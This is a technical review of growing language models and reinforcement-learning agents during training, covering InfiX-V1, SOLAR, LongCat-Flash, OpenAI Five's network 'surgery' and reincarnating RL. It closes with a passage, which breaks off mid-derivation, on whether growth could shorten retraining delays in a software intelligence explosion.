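| Step | Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More active experts | Slightly higher for a few steps, then lower than without growth |
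| 2 | More layers | Jumped, then fell below its old level in under 100 steps |
| 3 | More experts | Jumped, then took much longer to recover |
| 4 | More active experts | Same as step 1 |

Steps 1 and 4 add no weights, since the router only picks more of the existing experts. For step 2, the team stacked two overlapping copies of the model. In its smaller experiments, this turned 12 layers into 18, which corresponds to layers 1 to 9 of one copy followed by layers 4 to 12 of the other. Interposition would have disrupted the model's repeating pattern of attention layers, in which three attend only to recent tokens and the fourth attends to the whole text.

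The new experts in step 3 are copies of the experts that receive the most tokens. These experts are easy to find because the load-balancing system lowers an expert's routing bias when that expert receives too many tokens. The team added a little noise to each copy.

In earlier tests on a model with 16 billion parameters, expanding from 64 experts to 128 lowered the loss more than expanding to 80, but the gains took many tokens to appear. Raising the number of active experts from 6 to 8 helped immediately, and further increases to 10 and 12 helped less each time. InfiX AI therefore raised the number of active experts only slightly at each step.

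### A controlled saving of 20%

To measure how much compute growth saves, the team grew two small mixtures of experts, one from 0.9 to 1.4 billion parameters and the other from 2 to 3 billion. It compared each with a model of the final size trained from scratch on the same data. From every run, it branched off a learning-rate decay at about 17, 34, 67 and 101 billion tokens and recorded the loss at the end of the decay. It then fitted a curve to each set of results:

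from scratch: loss = 2.426 × C^−0.0597

one depth growth: loss = 2.394 × C^−0.0597

C is total compute, including the base model's, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations (a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that a grown model needs as a share of the baseline's:

C(grown) / C(scratch) = (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) = 0.9868^16.75 ≈ 0.80

That is a 20% saving, or a 25% speed-up. At equal compute, the grown model's loss is only 1.3% lower, so the estimated saving is sensitive to small errors. If one of the fitted coefficients were off by 0.1%, the saving would change by about 1.3 percentage points.

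This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the growth literature because it counts all the compute and both models finish their learning rate decay. The saving is far below the 80% that Bu reported for models grown from zero or one layer, but it is plausible for such a modest growth step. The shallower models use about 65% as much compute per token as the deeper ones, so training a smaller model first could not by itself have saved more than 35%, however late the growth came.

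But the result may not hold at the scale of InfiX-V1. The largest run used to fit the curves took about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations, while training InfiX-V1 at full size throughout would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁴, over 4,000 times as many. The team also fitted both curves with the same exponent, which forces the saving to be 20% at every scale, so the fit can't show whether the saving changes as models get larger.

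### More layers or more experts

InfiX AI compared depth and width growth on the model with 16 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results after 160 billion tokens. The average covers 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grown (27 layers, 64 experts, 6 active) | 41.5 | 36.2 | 59.6 |
| Grown to 72 experts, 8 active | 42.8 | 39.3 | 59.5 |
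| Grown to 128 experts, 12 active | 42.9 | 37.1 | 59.5 |
| Grown to 43 layers | 48.0 | 50.1 | 59.7 |

The grown models used more compute here because they were larger and trained on the same number of tokens. At equal compute, adding layers improved the average by 4.8 points, and growing to 72 experts with 8 active improved it by 0.7. In another run that used both kinds of growth in sequence, width growth gave a 0.9-point lead at equal compute, and depth growth then added 3.5 points.

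The extra layers helped a lot with mathematics and hardly at all with trivia, much as Saunshi and colleagues had found with MIDAS. But the baseline in this experiment is the small model that never grew. By the end, it had trained on more than 50 tokens per active parameter, when a larger model would normally use compute better. The 4.8-point gain therefore shows that a deeper model was worth having, but not that growing it took less compute than training all 43 layers from the start.

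### Eight times the "intelligence per compute"

The headline figure comes from comparing InfiX-V1 with other developers' models. Let S be a model's average benchmark score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and C the compute used to train it. InfiX AI assumes that each further point takes more compute as a model approaches a perfect score:

dC/dS = C / (α × (1 − S))

Integrating this gives C = K × (1 − S)^(−1/α). K stands for how much compute a training recipe needs to reach any given score, so a lower K is better. Intelligence per compute is defined as 1/K:

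intelligence per compute = (1 − S)^(−1/α) / C

The constant α describes how quickly errors fall as compute rises, and the team fitted it to the other open models in the comparison. *InfiX-V1* explains the fitting method but does not give the value of α where it defines the measure. The value matters because a small α turns a slight lead in score into a large lead in efficiency.

Two of the competing models allow a rough estimate of α. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3.8 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and their error rates are 19.1% and 20.7%. If both trained on the same amount of text, α would be about 0.06. InfiX-V1 scored 80.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 79.3. With that α, the 1.3-point difference would make InfiX-V1 count as 2.9 times as efficient even if the two models had used the same compute.

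Anything that raises the score therefore counts as a gain in efficiency, even if it has nothing to do with growth. InfiX AI filtered its data heavily and moved to harder and better material after each growth step. On the 16-billion-parameter model, changing the data mixture gradually instead of abruptly improved scores by about half a point. At InfiX-V1's level, with α at 0.06, half a point would count as a 50% gain in efficiency. The team also changed the optimiser during the run and redesigned the attention layers.

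The team's system for distributing experts across processors made training more than 8% faster but didn't reduce the number of operations, so it affects the measure only if C is based on processor hours. The team also took steps to keep training stable, such as using higher numerical precision in the router, and never had to restart from an earlier checkpoint.

InfiX AI chose 23 benchmarks from a pool of 44, favouring those that other developers often report and that give reliable, non-overlapping results. The criteria are sensible, but the scores are so close that a single test can change the ranking. Ling-3.1-Flash, another model in the comparison, scored 71 on C3, a Chinese reading test on which every other model scored about 97 or more. Without C3, Ling-3.1-Flash would have a higher average than InfiX-V1 (80.7 against 79.8).

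InfiX AI did not train a 209-billion-parameter model from scratch for comparison, so no experiment isolates what growth contributed at full size. In the controlled comparison, one depth growth gave a gain of 1.25 times. Even if all four growth steps had each helped that much, the combined gain would be about 2.4 times. Most of the factor of eight must therefore come from other parts of the recipe or from how the measure is defined.

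InfiX-V1's scores show that a model can still be competitive after four growth steps. Its average was within 0.3 points of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, though it has less than a third as many active parameters.

### FLM-101B and a trillion-parameter sequel

Earlier large models were even harder to compare with a baseline. In *FLM-101B*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2023) set out to train a model with more than 100 billion parameters for $100,000. They grew it twice, masking the new weights at first. The last column gives the average score on four English tests, two of them sampled.

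| Parameters | Tokens | Days | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 245 billion | 9.6 | 39.2 |
| 51 billion | 40 billion | 5.4 | 41.8 |
| 101 billion | 27 billion | 6.5 | 44.4 |

Training took 21.5 days on 192 processors. Li and colleagues estimate that training a model with 101 billion parameters throughout would have taken 76.7 days, so they report a saving of 72%. But their estimate assumes that such a model would process the same number of tokens, not that it would stop at the same loss. Only 8.5% of the tokens passed through the full-size model, and a model trained at full size from the start would probably have been better. The team considered a direct comparison impractical at this scale.

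A smaller model might also have been a better use of the money. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, FLM-101B's compute would suit a model with about 21 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model in Meta's first Llama series used slightly less compute and averaged 49.7 on the full versions of the same tests, compared with 43.9 for FLM-101B. Nearly half of FLM-101B's training text was Chinese, which puts it at a disadvantage on tests in English. Even so, the result is poor evidence for growing a model to this size with so little compute.

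In the sequel, *52B to 1T*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 52 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, then grew it to 102 billion parameters and trained it on another 300 billion tokens. Finally, they grew it to 1.08 trillion parameters and trained it on only 15.7 billion more tokens, or about one token for every 70 parameters.

The team measured how much each layer changed its input and preferred to copy the layers that changed it least, which were mostly in the middle of the network. Running such a layer twice changes the result relatively little. The loss kept falling and training did not diverge after either growth step, so a model of this size can be trained this way. But the team did not have the budget for a full set of benchmarks or a from-scratch baseline, so the experiment does not show how much growing the model saved.

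### SOLAR 10.7B

In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) at the South Korean company Upstage enlarged Mistral 7B, a 32-layer model that another company had trained. They made two copies of its weights, removed the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and joined the two. The new model runs Mistral's layers 1 to 24 and then its layers 9 to 32, 48 in total.

The overlap is meant to reduce the mismatch at the join. The output of layer 24 goes into a copy of layer 9, which should be a smaller jump than in plain stacking, where the output of layer 32 goes into a copy of layer 1. The enlarged model was still worse than Mistral 7B at first, but it recovered quickly with more training. Kim and colleagues removed 8 layers because the resulting model fit their hardware, and did not establish whether another number would work better. InfiX AI later used the same kind of overlap.

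SOLAR averaged 66.0 on six tests, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B and 65.9 for Qwen 14B. More than half of its gain over Mistral came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. Some of that increase could come from the extra training text rather than the extra layers. Separating the two effects would require training Mistral 7B further on the same text, but Kim and colleagues compared SOLAR with models that other developers had released.

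### LongCat-Flash

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger commercial model also built by growth, a mixture of experts from the Chinese company Meituan with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active on an average token. Meituan trained a 14-layer version on "tens of billions of tokens", stacked two copies to make 28 layers, and trained the result on the rest of about 20 trillion tokens. Meituan continued the learning-rate schedule from where the smaller model had stopped.

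Training the smaller model first saved almost no compute because that stage was so short. If the 14-layer model trained on 50 billion tokens, Meituan saved about as much compute as the full model uses on 25 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the run. Growth could have helped substantially only by giving the large model a better start than random weights.

Meituan reports that in smaller experiments, grown models consistently ended with lower loss than models started from random weights. It presents one of these experiments, on a model with 6 billion active parameters, in which the grown model's loss was higher at first but lower by the end. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* does not estimate how much compute this advantage saves. It guesses that small models find good weights faster and that growth may prevent a kind of collapse in the parameters. This is respectable evidence that a company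 found growth worth using on an expensive model, but the size of the benefit at 560 billion parameters is unknown.

Meituan trained at least one later model from scratch instead of growing it. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) describes this model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters. It has the same general architecture, but almost half of its parameters are in a new kind of table for short sequences of tokens.

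### Reusing 2% of a model

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different approach from Upstage, the company behind SOLAR. Its 250-billion-parameter flagship has 48 layers, the same number and width as its 102-billion-parameter predecessor, but 320 experts per layer instead of 128. It also replaces attention in three-quarters of its layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones.

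Upstage copied only the weights that still fitted:

- the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back (1.61 billion weights)
- the attention weights in the 12 layers that kept ordinary attention (0.91 billion)
- two of the attention matrices in the other 36 layers (2.42 billion)
- the one expert in each layer that processes every token (0.75 billion)

Together with the small normalisation steps, these make up 5.69 billion weights, or 2.3% of the new model. The 320 other experts in each layer started from random numbers. Upstage could not match them one to one with the old 128, and it feared that using copies would leave the experts too similar to specialise. *EMO* suggests that the choice between copied and random experts may matter little in a long training run. When it doubled a model from 16 experts to 32, both led to nearly the same final loss, given enough tokens.

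In a test on a model with 200 billion parameters, the transferred weights cut the training needed to reach a loss of 1.8 by 41%, from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. This was very early in training. The full run used about 12 trillion tokens, so a lead of 8.9 billion would be less than 0.1% of it. The ratio between the two token counts grew from 1.15 at a loss of 2.6 to 1.7 at a loss of 1.8 and was still growing at that point, so the final advantage could be larger, but the test was too short to tell.

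### What laboratories disclose

*Reversible Foundations* calls growth an "open secret" that many laboratories use but few explain. It describes LightningLM, a mixture of experts with about 120 billion parameters. One researcher grew it from a dense model with 1.78 billion parameters, using machines with eight processors each. At the largest size, the experts' original weights stayed compressed, and training changed only 2.26 billion added parameters. The paper reports no benchmark scores or baseline, so LightningLM mainly shows that growth can make a very large model feasible on little hardware.

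Some companies have openly reused weights. In 2024, Alibaba's Qwen team upcycled a dense model with 1.8 billion parameters into Qwen1.5-MoE, which performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters and cost roughly a quarter as much to train. *Reversible Foundations* gives much weaker evidence that OpenAI did the same. OpenAI disclosed that it had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller training runs, but did not explain how. A developer can predict a large model's loss by fitting a curve to small models' results, without reusing their weights, so the disclosure doesn't show whether GPT-4 or any later OpenAI flagship began from an older model.

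According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, every other recent large model that mixes ordinary and linear attention started from scratch rather than from a smaller model, as far as Solar Open 2's developers know. They cite models from the Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax teams.

A change of architecture is probably the main obstacle to reusing weights. In a small test, Upstage switched to linear attention and dropped the explicit encoding of token positions, which together cut the tokens needed to reach a given loss by about 17%. The complete new design reached 55% on MMLU after 210 billion tokens, while the old one needed 671 billion. A developer who keeps the old architecture to reuse all its weights gives up improvements like these, which can be as large as the 20% that InfiX AI measured for growth.

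Growing a model also adds work, because the recipes are less established than those for training from scratch. Training the trillion-parameter model showed that some lessons from small models no longer applied at that size, and that the learning rates and other settings used after growth needed further study.

A finished model may also be a poor starting point for growing a larger one. Meituan's experiments suggested that training the smaller model for too long can make the larger one learn less from each token. Wang, Ding and colleagues likewise recommended growing from a version saved before the learning rate decays. A laboratory that plans to grow its next model from its current one should therefore keep early versions of the current model. It should also choose an architecture that both can share.

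## OpenAI Five, a game-playing network enlarged during training

OpenAI Five was a neural network that learned to play the video game Dota 2. Reusing a model's trained weights usually means keeping most of its design, but *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI changed the network's size, inputs and actions, and the version of the game, over ten months, carrying over the trained weights each time. The team then trained a second network from scratch with the final design, which gave them a comparison that most large growth projects lack.

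In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base in games of about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five learned to play by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Its training data came from games against itself, 80% against its current version and the rest against older ones. Most of the network's 159 million parameters were in an LSTM, a layer that acts as a memory by feeding its output back into itself at the next time step. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

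### Surgery

The design kept changing because the team improved the training process, added parts of the game it had left out at first, and had to follow the publisher's updates. The team moved to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG. It carried the weights over from one design to the next with tools it called "surgery".

To widen an ordinary layer, the team gave each new unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. In the earlier example with y = 2h₁ + 4h₂, a new unit h₃ would start with an outgoing weight of 0, so the output would stay at 10. Training can still change that weight at the first step. A Net2Net copy can stay identical to the original unit during training, but h₃ avoids this problem because its incoming weights are random.

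The LSTM was harder to widen because each unit's output feeds back into all the others. Random weights of ordinary size would disturb the old units, while setting every new weight to zero would leave the new units identical to one another. The team used small random weights, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's skill rating, so the widened network only approximately preserved the original function. In principle, the team could have avoided both problems by setting to zero only the weights through which new units affect the old ones and the output.

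New inputs were simpler. When the team added timers for certain game events, it connected them with weights of zero. The old and new networks then took different lists of numbers but chose actions with the same probabilities in every game situation:

π(new)(E(new)(s)) = π(old)(E(old)(s))

Here s is the state of the game, E turns it into a list of numbers, and π turns that list into a probability for each action.

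Adding new actions and rules can't preserve the network's behaviour in this way. The team introduced many of them gradually, raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%. It learned to do this after giving the network control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price. A hand-written script had previously made that decision, and the network was worse at it initially. Because both sides now misused buyback, the agent adapted its whole strategy to badly played games, and its skill fell.

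After each operation, the team held the learning rate at zero for several hours so that the optimiser's running averages could adjust. The team also had to convert the older versions of the network that served as opponents.

Surgery could rarely remove parts of the network, so obsolete inputs stayed in place, fixed at constant values. One failed experiment left behind 128 parameters. A team member later found by accident that setting them to zero produced an agent that won about 55% of games against the unaltered one, though Berner and colleagues do not know why.

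### One large growth step

The team performed over twenty surgeries in ten months, and many other attempts failed. Only one of the changes the team lists made the network much bigger. In August 2018, less than two months into the run, the team doubled the LSTM from 2,048 units to 4,096, which raised the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million. All the later changes together added fewer than 2 million parameters.

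OpenAI Five mainly provides evidence about a single case of early width growth. The enlarged network kept learning for a long time, and OpenAI reported that the version that played OG won 99.9% of games against the August 2018 version. Without a run that kept the smaller LSTM, we can't tell how much of that improvement came from the extra units.

### The Rerun experiment

In May 2019 the team began training Rerun, a new network that started from random weights and used the final design and a simplified training schedule. The figures below include only the compute used to update weights.

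| | Original run | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Compute | 7.1 × 10²² operations | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Parameters at the start | 43 million | 159 million |
| Learning rate at the end | 0.000001 | 0.000005 |

Rerun used about 18% of the original's compute and won over 98% of games against the original's final version. Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas the original had levelled off at a lower skill. The learning-rate schedule can't explain Rerun's lead, since the original's learning rate had fallen further.

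Rerun also had the advantages of training at full size on the final version of the game and using settings the team had learned from the original run. The team had tested those settings on the original network, including through a frantic series of learning-rate changes in the days before a tournament. The experiment shows that a long inherited run can end up performing much worse than a clean restart, but it doesn't prove that the old weights were the cause. A better test would have been to train the original network for two more months with Rerun's settings.

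Restarting also had a drawback, as Rerun's agents got worse once they began to use the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies. They kept improving when the team banned it. The original run did not have this problem, perhaps because the team added the item late, after changing how the heroes shared rewards. This suggests that introducing new material in a particular order can help a network learn.

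Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of twenty major surgeries, at two months per restart, would have taken 40 months instead of 10. They call this a naive comparison, because in practice they would have made fewer changes. By the same arithmetic, five restarts would have taken 10 months and about as much compute as the original run. Surgery therefore saved time only if the project needed more than about five complete training runs to reach its final design.

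The project probably needed more training runs than Rerun, the final restart, or at least longer ones, because Rerun's two months depended on lessons from the original run. Some features also mattered only at high skill, so the team could not have tested them on a new, weak agent. With surgery, the team always had a strong agent to experiment on. Inheriting weights during development and restarting once at the end took about a year in total and produced the best agent. But the restart was possible only because the design had stopped changing and retraining took just two months.

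### Why the original may have levelled off

One possible cause is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, tested for it in agents that play Atari games. Partway through training, they froze the last layers of the network and added two identical copies of those layers with new random weights:

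output = old layers (frozen) + new copy (trained) − new copy (frozen)

The new copies cancel each other out at first, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The number of trainable weights also stays the same. If the agent then improves faster than an unmodified one, the old layers had probably lost some ability to learn. In the game Phoenix, where the agent had stopped improving, this change doubled its final score. In Assault it made no difference, because the agent had failed to discover an action that had become useful.

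Wang, Guo and colleagues suggest in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) that large training steps may have damaged OpenAI Five in this way. They trained agents on the card game Slay the Spire 2. Almost half the units became inactive in an early agent trained with large steps. Later agents, whose behaviour changed much less at each step, showed no such damage after billions of decisions. This makes the explanation plausible, but they did not test it on OpenAI Five.

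*Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a long training run can stall. In a network with normalisation layers, growing weights have the same effect as a falling learning rate, so learning can slow almost to a stop even if the developer never lowers the rate.

A network that inherits its behaviour from an older version of a game may also keep avoiding options that have since become useful, because an agent learns little about options it no longer tries. Wang, Guo and colleagues' agent stopped choosing one card after a game update weakened it. When they later restored the card's original rule and offered it to the agent 156 times, the agent never chose it. It took a further 400 to 500 million decisions of training for the agent to regain about half of its former preference for the card.

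How much inheritance helps also depends on the change to the game. After an update whose effect came mainly from one card, the same team's agents recovered within three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience needed to train from scratch. When another update rebalanced 40 cards, one agent's win rate fell from 55% to 21%, and it recovered no faster than it had first learned.

### Reincarnating reinforcement learning

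Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of reuse into a general research method in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*. They use "reincarnation" to mean passing earlier computational work from one version of an agent to the next, such as weights, recorded games or a trained agent's behaviour. They cite OpenAI Five as an improvised example and note that surgery works only for certain changes of architecture.

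Their own method, QDagger, transfers behaviour instead of weights, so it is not a growth operator. A new network, the student, first learns from games recorded by the old agent, its teacher. It then plays for itself, and its loss has two parts:

loss = ordinary reinforcement-learning loss + λ × difference from the teacher's choices

The weight λ falls to zero during training, which frees the student to surpass its teacher. The student can have any architecture.

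In the main experiments, on ten Atari games, an agent already trained on 200 million frames needed only 20 million more, with an improved training method, to match one trained from scratch on 400 million. The additional training took hours instead of a week. Counting the earlier training, the agent used 45% fewer frames, though some of that saving may be due to the improved method rather than to reuse.

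Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues then used this agent, which had three convolutional layers, to teach a network with 15. The larger student overtook its teacher within 5 million frames and stayed ahead of an identical network trained from scratch for all 50 million frames of the comparison. The network trained from scratch needed about 50 million more frames, or two days on one processor, to catch up. This comparison doesn't count the more than 200 million frames used to train the teacher.

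The head start did not always last. When a larger network learned to control a simulated running humanoid, it led for 10 million steps, until the network trained from scratch caught up. The inherited behaviour saved 10 to 12 hours of training but did not change the final skill.

### Larger agents from smaller ones

Training a new network to imitate the old one may keep what the agent has learned while avoiding whatever limits the old weights. OpenAI did this when it wanted to change the architecture of the network controlling a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube. According to *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), the team rarely trained from scratch, and each restart would have lost weeks or months of progress.

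The clearest evidence at a larger scale comes from DeepMind. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained agents to solve unfamiliar tasks in a simulated 3D world. When both started from scratch, a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. When both first imitated a 23-million-parameter teacher for 4 billion frames of a 22-billion-frame run, the larger one did clearly better. In a separate test, a student the same size as its teacher did better than the teacher would have with the same total experience, so the benefit was more than a head start. Bauer and colleagues suspect that early training leaves a network with poor internal representations, which a fresh student avoids.

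Growing the weights directly has helped in smaller experiments. In *Growing with Experience*, Fehring, Lindauer and Eimer (2025) added Net2Net layers to agents during training, and the grown agents beat fixed networks of the same depth by up to 72% on a simulated walking task. But on a simple navigation task, a fixed network with one layer beat all the grown ones. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports gains over fixed networks of the same final size. Nikishin and colleagues found that an Atari agent they enlarged a quarter of the way through training matched a network that was larger from the start, and needed about 20 fewer hours on one processor.

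### What carries over to language models

Inheriting trained weights has an advantage in games that it lacks in language-model pretraining, because a skilled agent immediately generates better games to learn from, whereas a pretraining text is the same for every model. Generating games is also a large expense. For OpenAI Five, updating the weights accounted for only about 30% of the cost, and most of the rest went on playing. In the forum thread *MCTS beginner questions*, Richardson, Pascutto and jp discuss the same bottleneck in the Go program Leela Zero. Pascutto, Leela Zero's developer, had enlarged its network both with Net2Net and by retraining on stored games. The Go program KataGo also moved to larger networks by training them on games that smaller ones had played, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). By reusing games, such projects can save most of their earlier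 work without keeping any weights.

The growth operators may not transfer to language models either. *Stacking Your Transformers* widened a language model using a rule that closely resembles OpenAI's rule for ordinary layers, and this took 22% more compute than training from scratch. OpenAI Five also had only one LSTM layer, so it provides no evidence about adding layers to a transformer.

Rerun's victory is also weak evidence that a grown language model would level off early, because pretraining data is much more stable than a game-playing agent's training data. The agent's data changes as it and its opponents play differently, which is one suspected cause of lost plasticity. Still, Liew and colleagues found that dense models trained for longer before upcycling learn more slowly afterward, which is a partial parallel.

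The closest match in language model training is the reinforcement learning that developers apply after pretraining, since the models also generate their own attempts at each task. Developers already start that stage from pretrained weights, and Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues compare reincarnation to building on pretrained models. But the game experiments did not test whether a language model keeps the skills gained from reinforcement learning when a developer enlarges it, or whether a larger model could learn those skills faster from the smaller one.

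The lesson about development time depends less on the type of network. Inheriting weights is most useful while a design changes faster than a developer can retrain from scratch. The time a restart takes matters to forecasts of AI progress for the same reason. Once the design is stable, OpenAI's experience suggests that at least one run from scratch is worthwhile, to check what the inherited model failed to learn.

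## Whether growth could shorten the training of an AI researcher's successors

If AI takes over AI research, the design of language models could also change faster than developers can retrain them from scratch. An AI system that improves AI software would become a better researcher and so find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion, because it could continue without more processors. "Software" covers everything that makes models better except compute, such as algorithms, training data and the tools a model can use.

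OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached the first stage, an automated "research intern", in September. This system can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities.

One objection to a software intelligence explosion is that retraining takes time. A better training algorithm doesn't improve the AI researcher that discovered it until developers use it to train a successor. Training a leading model takes months, and the researcher has to wait for the run to finish however fast it thinks.

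### From five doublings to six

Tom Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He measures acceleration by how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles, so a lower number means faster acceleration. His median estimate, ignoring retraining, is about five doublings, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten.

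Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, so doubling the overall pace means halving the time for both steps. The first five doublings of algorithmic efficiency halve the time it takes to find improvements. The developer can use a sixth to halve the training time, since algorithms that are twice as efficient can train an equally capable model with half the compute. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two.

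Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the same adjustment into a larger simulation. If the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. Each therefore takes 87% as long when N = 5, and 89% as long when retraining raises N to 6. They estimate a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year with retraining included, and 56% without it.

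The figure barely moves partly because of their inputs. They give 5 as a rough median for N, but the median values of the two parameters that determine N imply a starting value of about 20, and going from 20 to 21 changes little. In the simulations where progress is slowing, retraining also makes the slowdown more gradual, which probably explains why the chance rises slightly.

### A longer delay in the toy model

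Davidson's note also contains a simple spreadsheet model in which retraining matters much more. The model starts just after a developer trains the first AI that can fully automate AI research, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass in the model before software efficiency becomes infinite. Real progress would hit some limit first, so the months are useful mainly for comparing the columns.

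| Doublings of software per doubling of pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. The "five becomes six" analysis gives a much smaller delay because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, whereas the spreadsheet has a long run taking place when software progress is already very fast.

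The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Davidson put their length at about three months in March 2025, so at that rate they would take about five months at the end of 2026.

But there is a limit to how long a run is worth making. A developer who starts later can use better algorithms and processors, so a very long run will finish behind a shorter one that started after it. Suppose efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, and a run of length L must end on a fixed date. The run keeps the methods it started with, so starting earlier gives more training time but worse methods, and the effective compute is proportional to

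L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and processors 1.35 times as cost-effective, which gives

L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

On current trends, leading runs will reach that length around 2027. If software efficiency instead doubled every month, as Davidson assumes for the start of his model, the same formula would give about six weeks. A developer would then have good reason to cut its runs well below 100 days, so the 30-day column is probably more realistic.

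### The spreadsheet already assumes inheritance

Davidson's spreadsheet assumes that retraining builds on the first AI's weights. That AI takes 10²⁹ operations to train over 100 days, or 10²⁷ a day. Afterwards, half of that capacity goes to research and half to continual retraining, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations a day. The spreadsheet adds each new operation to the total from the original run, and gives it more weight as algorithms improve.

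After 60 days, each operation achieves as much as four did at the start. If the average multiplier over those 60 days is about two, retraining has added 60 × 5 × 10²⁶ × 2 = 6 × 10²⁸ effective operations, bringing the total to 1.6 × 10²⁹. The AI is then 1.6 times as productive a researcher as it was at the start.

This works only if every successor keeps the full benefit of its predecessor's training. A successor that starts from random weights begins at zero. If the developer began such a run on day 60, with algorithms four times as efficient and the same share of the processors, it would need

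1.6 × 10²⁹ / (4 × 5 × 10²⁶) = 80 days

to reach the level that the continually trained model already had. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, made a version of the spreadsheet in which every new model trains from scratch. Davidson mentions it without giving its results, but by this arithmetic the delay should be longer than in his own version.

Davidson's 16 months already counts the benefit of inheriting earlier training, so subtracting a further saving for growth would count it twice. Growth is one way a developer could try to achieve the 16-month figure, because it reuses earlier training in a larger model.

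### What a fixed saving is worth

A saving from growth does fit Davidson's first analysis, in which each successor trains from scratch. The 20% saving that InfiX AI measured would shorten a 100-day run to 80 days, if time fell in proportion to compute. To get the same result from better algorithms, software efficiency would have to rise 1.25-fold. In doublings, that is

log₂(1 / (1 − 0.2)) = log₂ 1.25 = 0.32

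The 80% saving that Bu reported would shorten the run to 20 days, which equals log₂ 5, or 2.3 doublings.

Either saving is a one-time gain. Suppose better software halves the training time from each successor to the next:

| Successor | From scratch | Growth saves 20% | Growth saves 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 80 days | 20 days |
| Second | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Third | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Fourth | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |

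Growth shortens every run, but each successor still takes half as long as the one before, whether growth saves nothing, 20% or 80%. If growth saves 20% each time, the fourth successor takes 20% less compute than training it from scratch. Multiplying the four savings to get 59% would be a mistake, because each is relative to training that same successor from scratch. The developer therefore keeps a constant lead of 0.32 doublings over training from scratch.

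In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson applies the same reasoning to delays caused by a shortage of good data. If the shortage lengthens every step by the same factor, such as 50%, the whole process takes longer, but this doesn't change whether each step is shorter than the last.

A one-time gain matters less the faster software is already improving. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, a 20% saving in compute equals about five weeks of ordinary software progress, and an 80% saving equals about eight months. At twofold, the same savings equal nearly four months and more than two years. The larger saving would clearly matter if it held on fresh text.

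### How much a successor could inherit

Both of those savings come from growth within one training run, where the developer trains a small base model specifically to grow it. A developer can do this with a new base model for every successor. The developer could instead grow the previous flagship, but then the savings are limited, for simple arithmetical reasons.

Suppose a predecessor took C operations to train and its successor would take rC from scratch. If the old compute counts one for one towards the new model, the successor needs only rC − C more operations, so inheritance saves

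C / rC = 1/r

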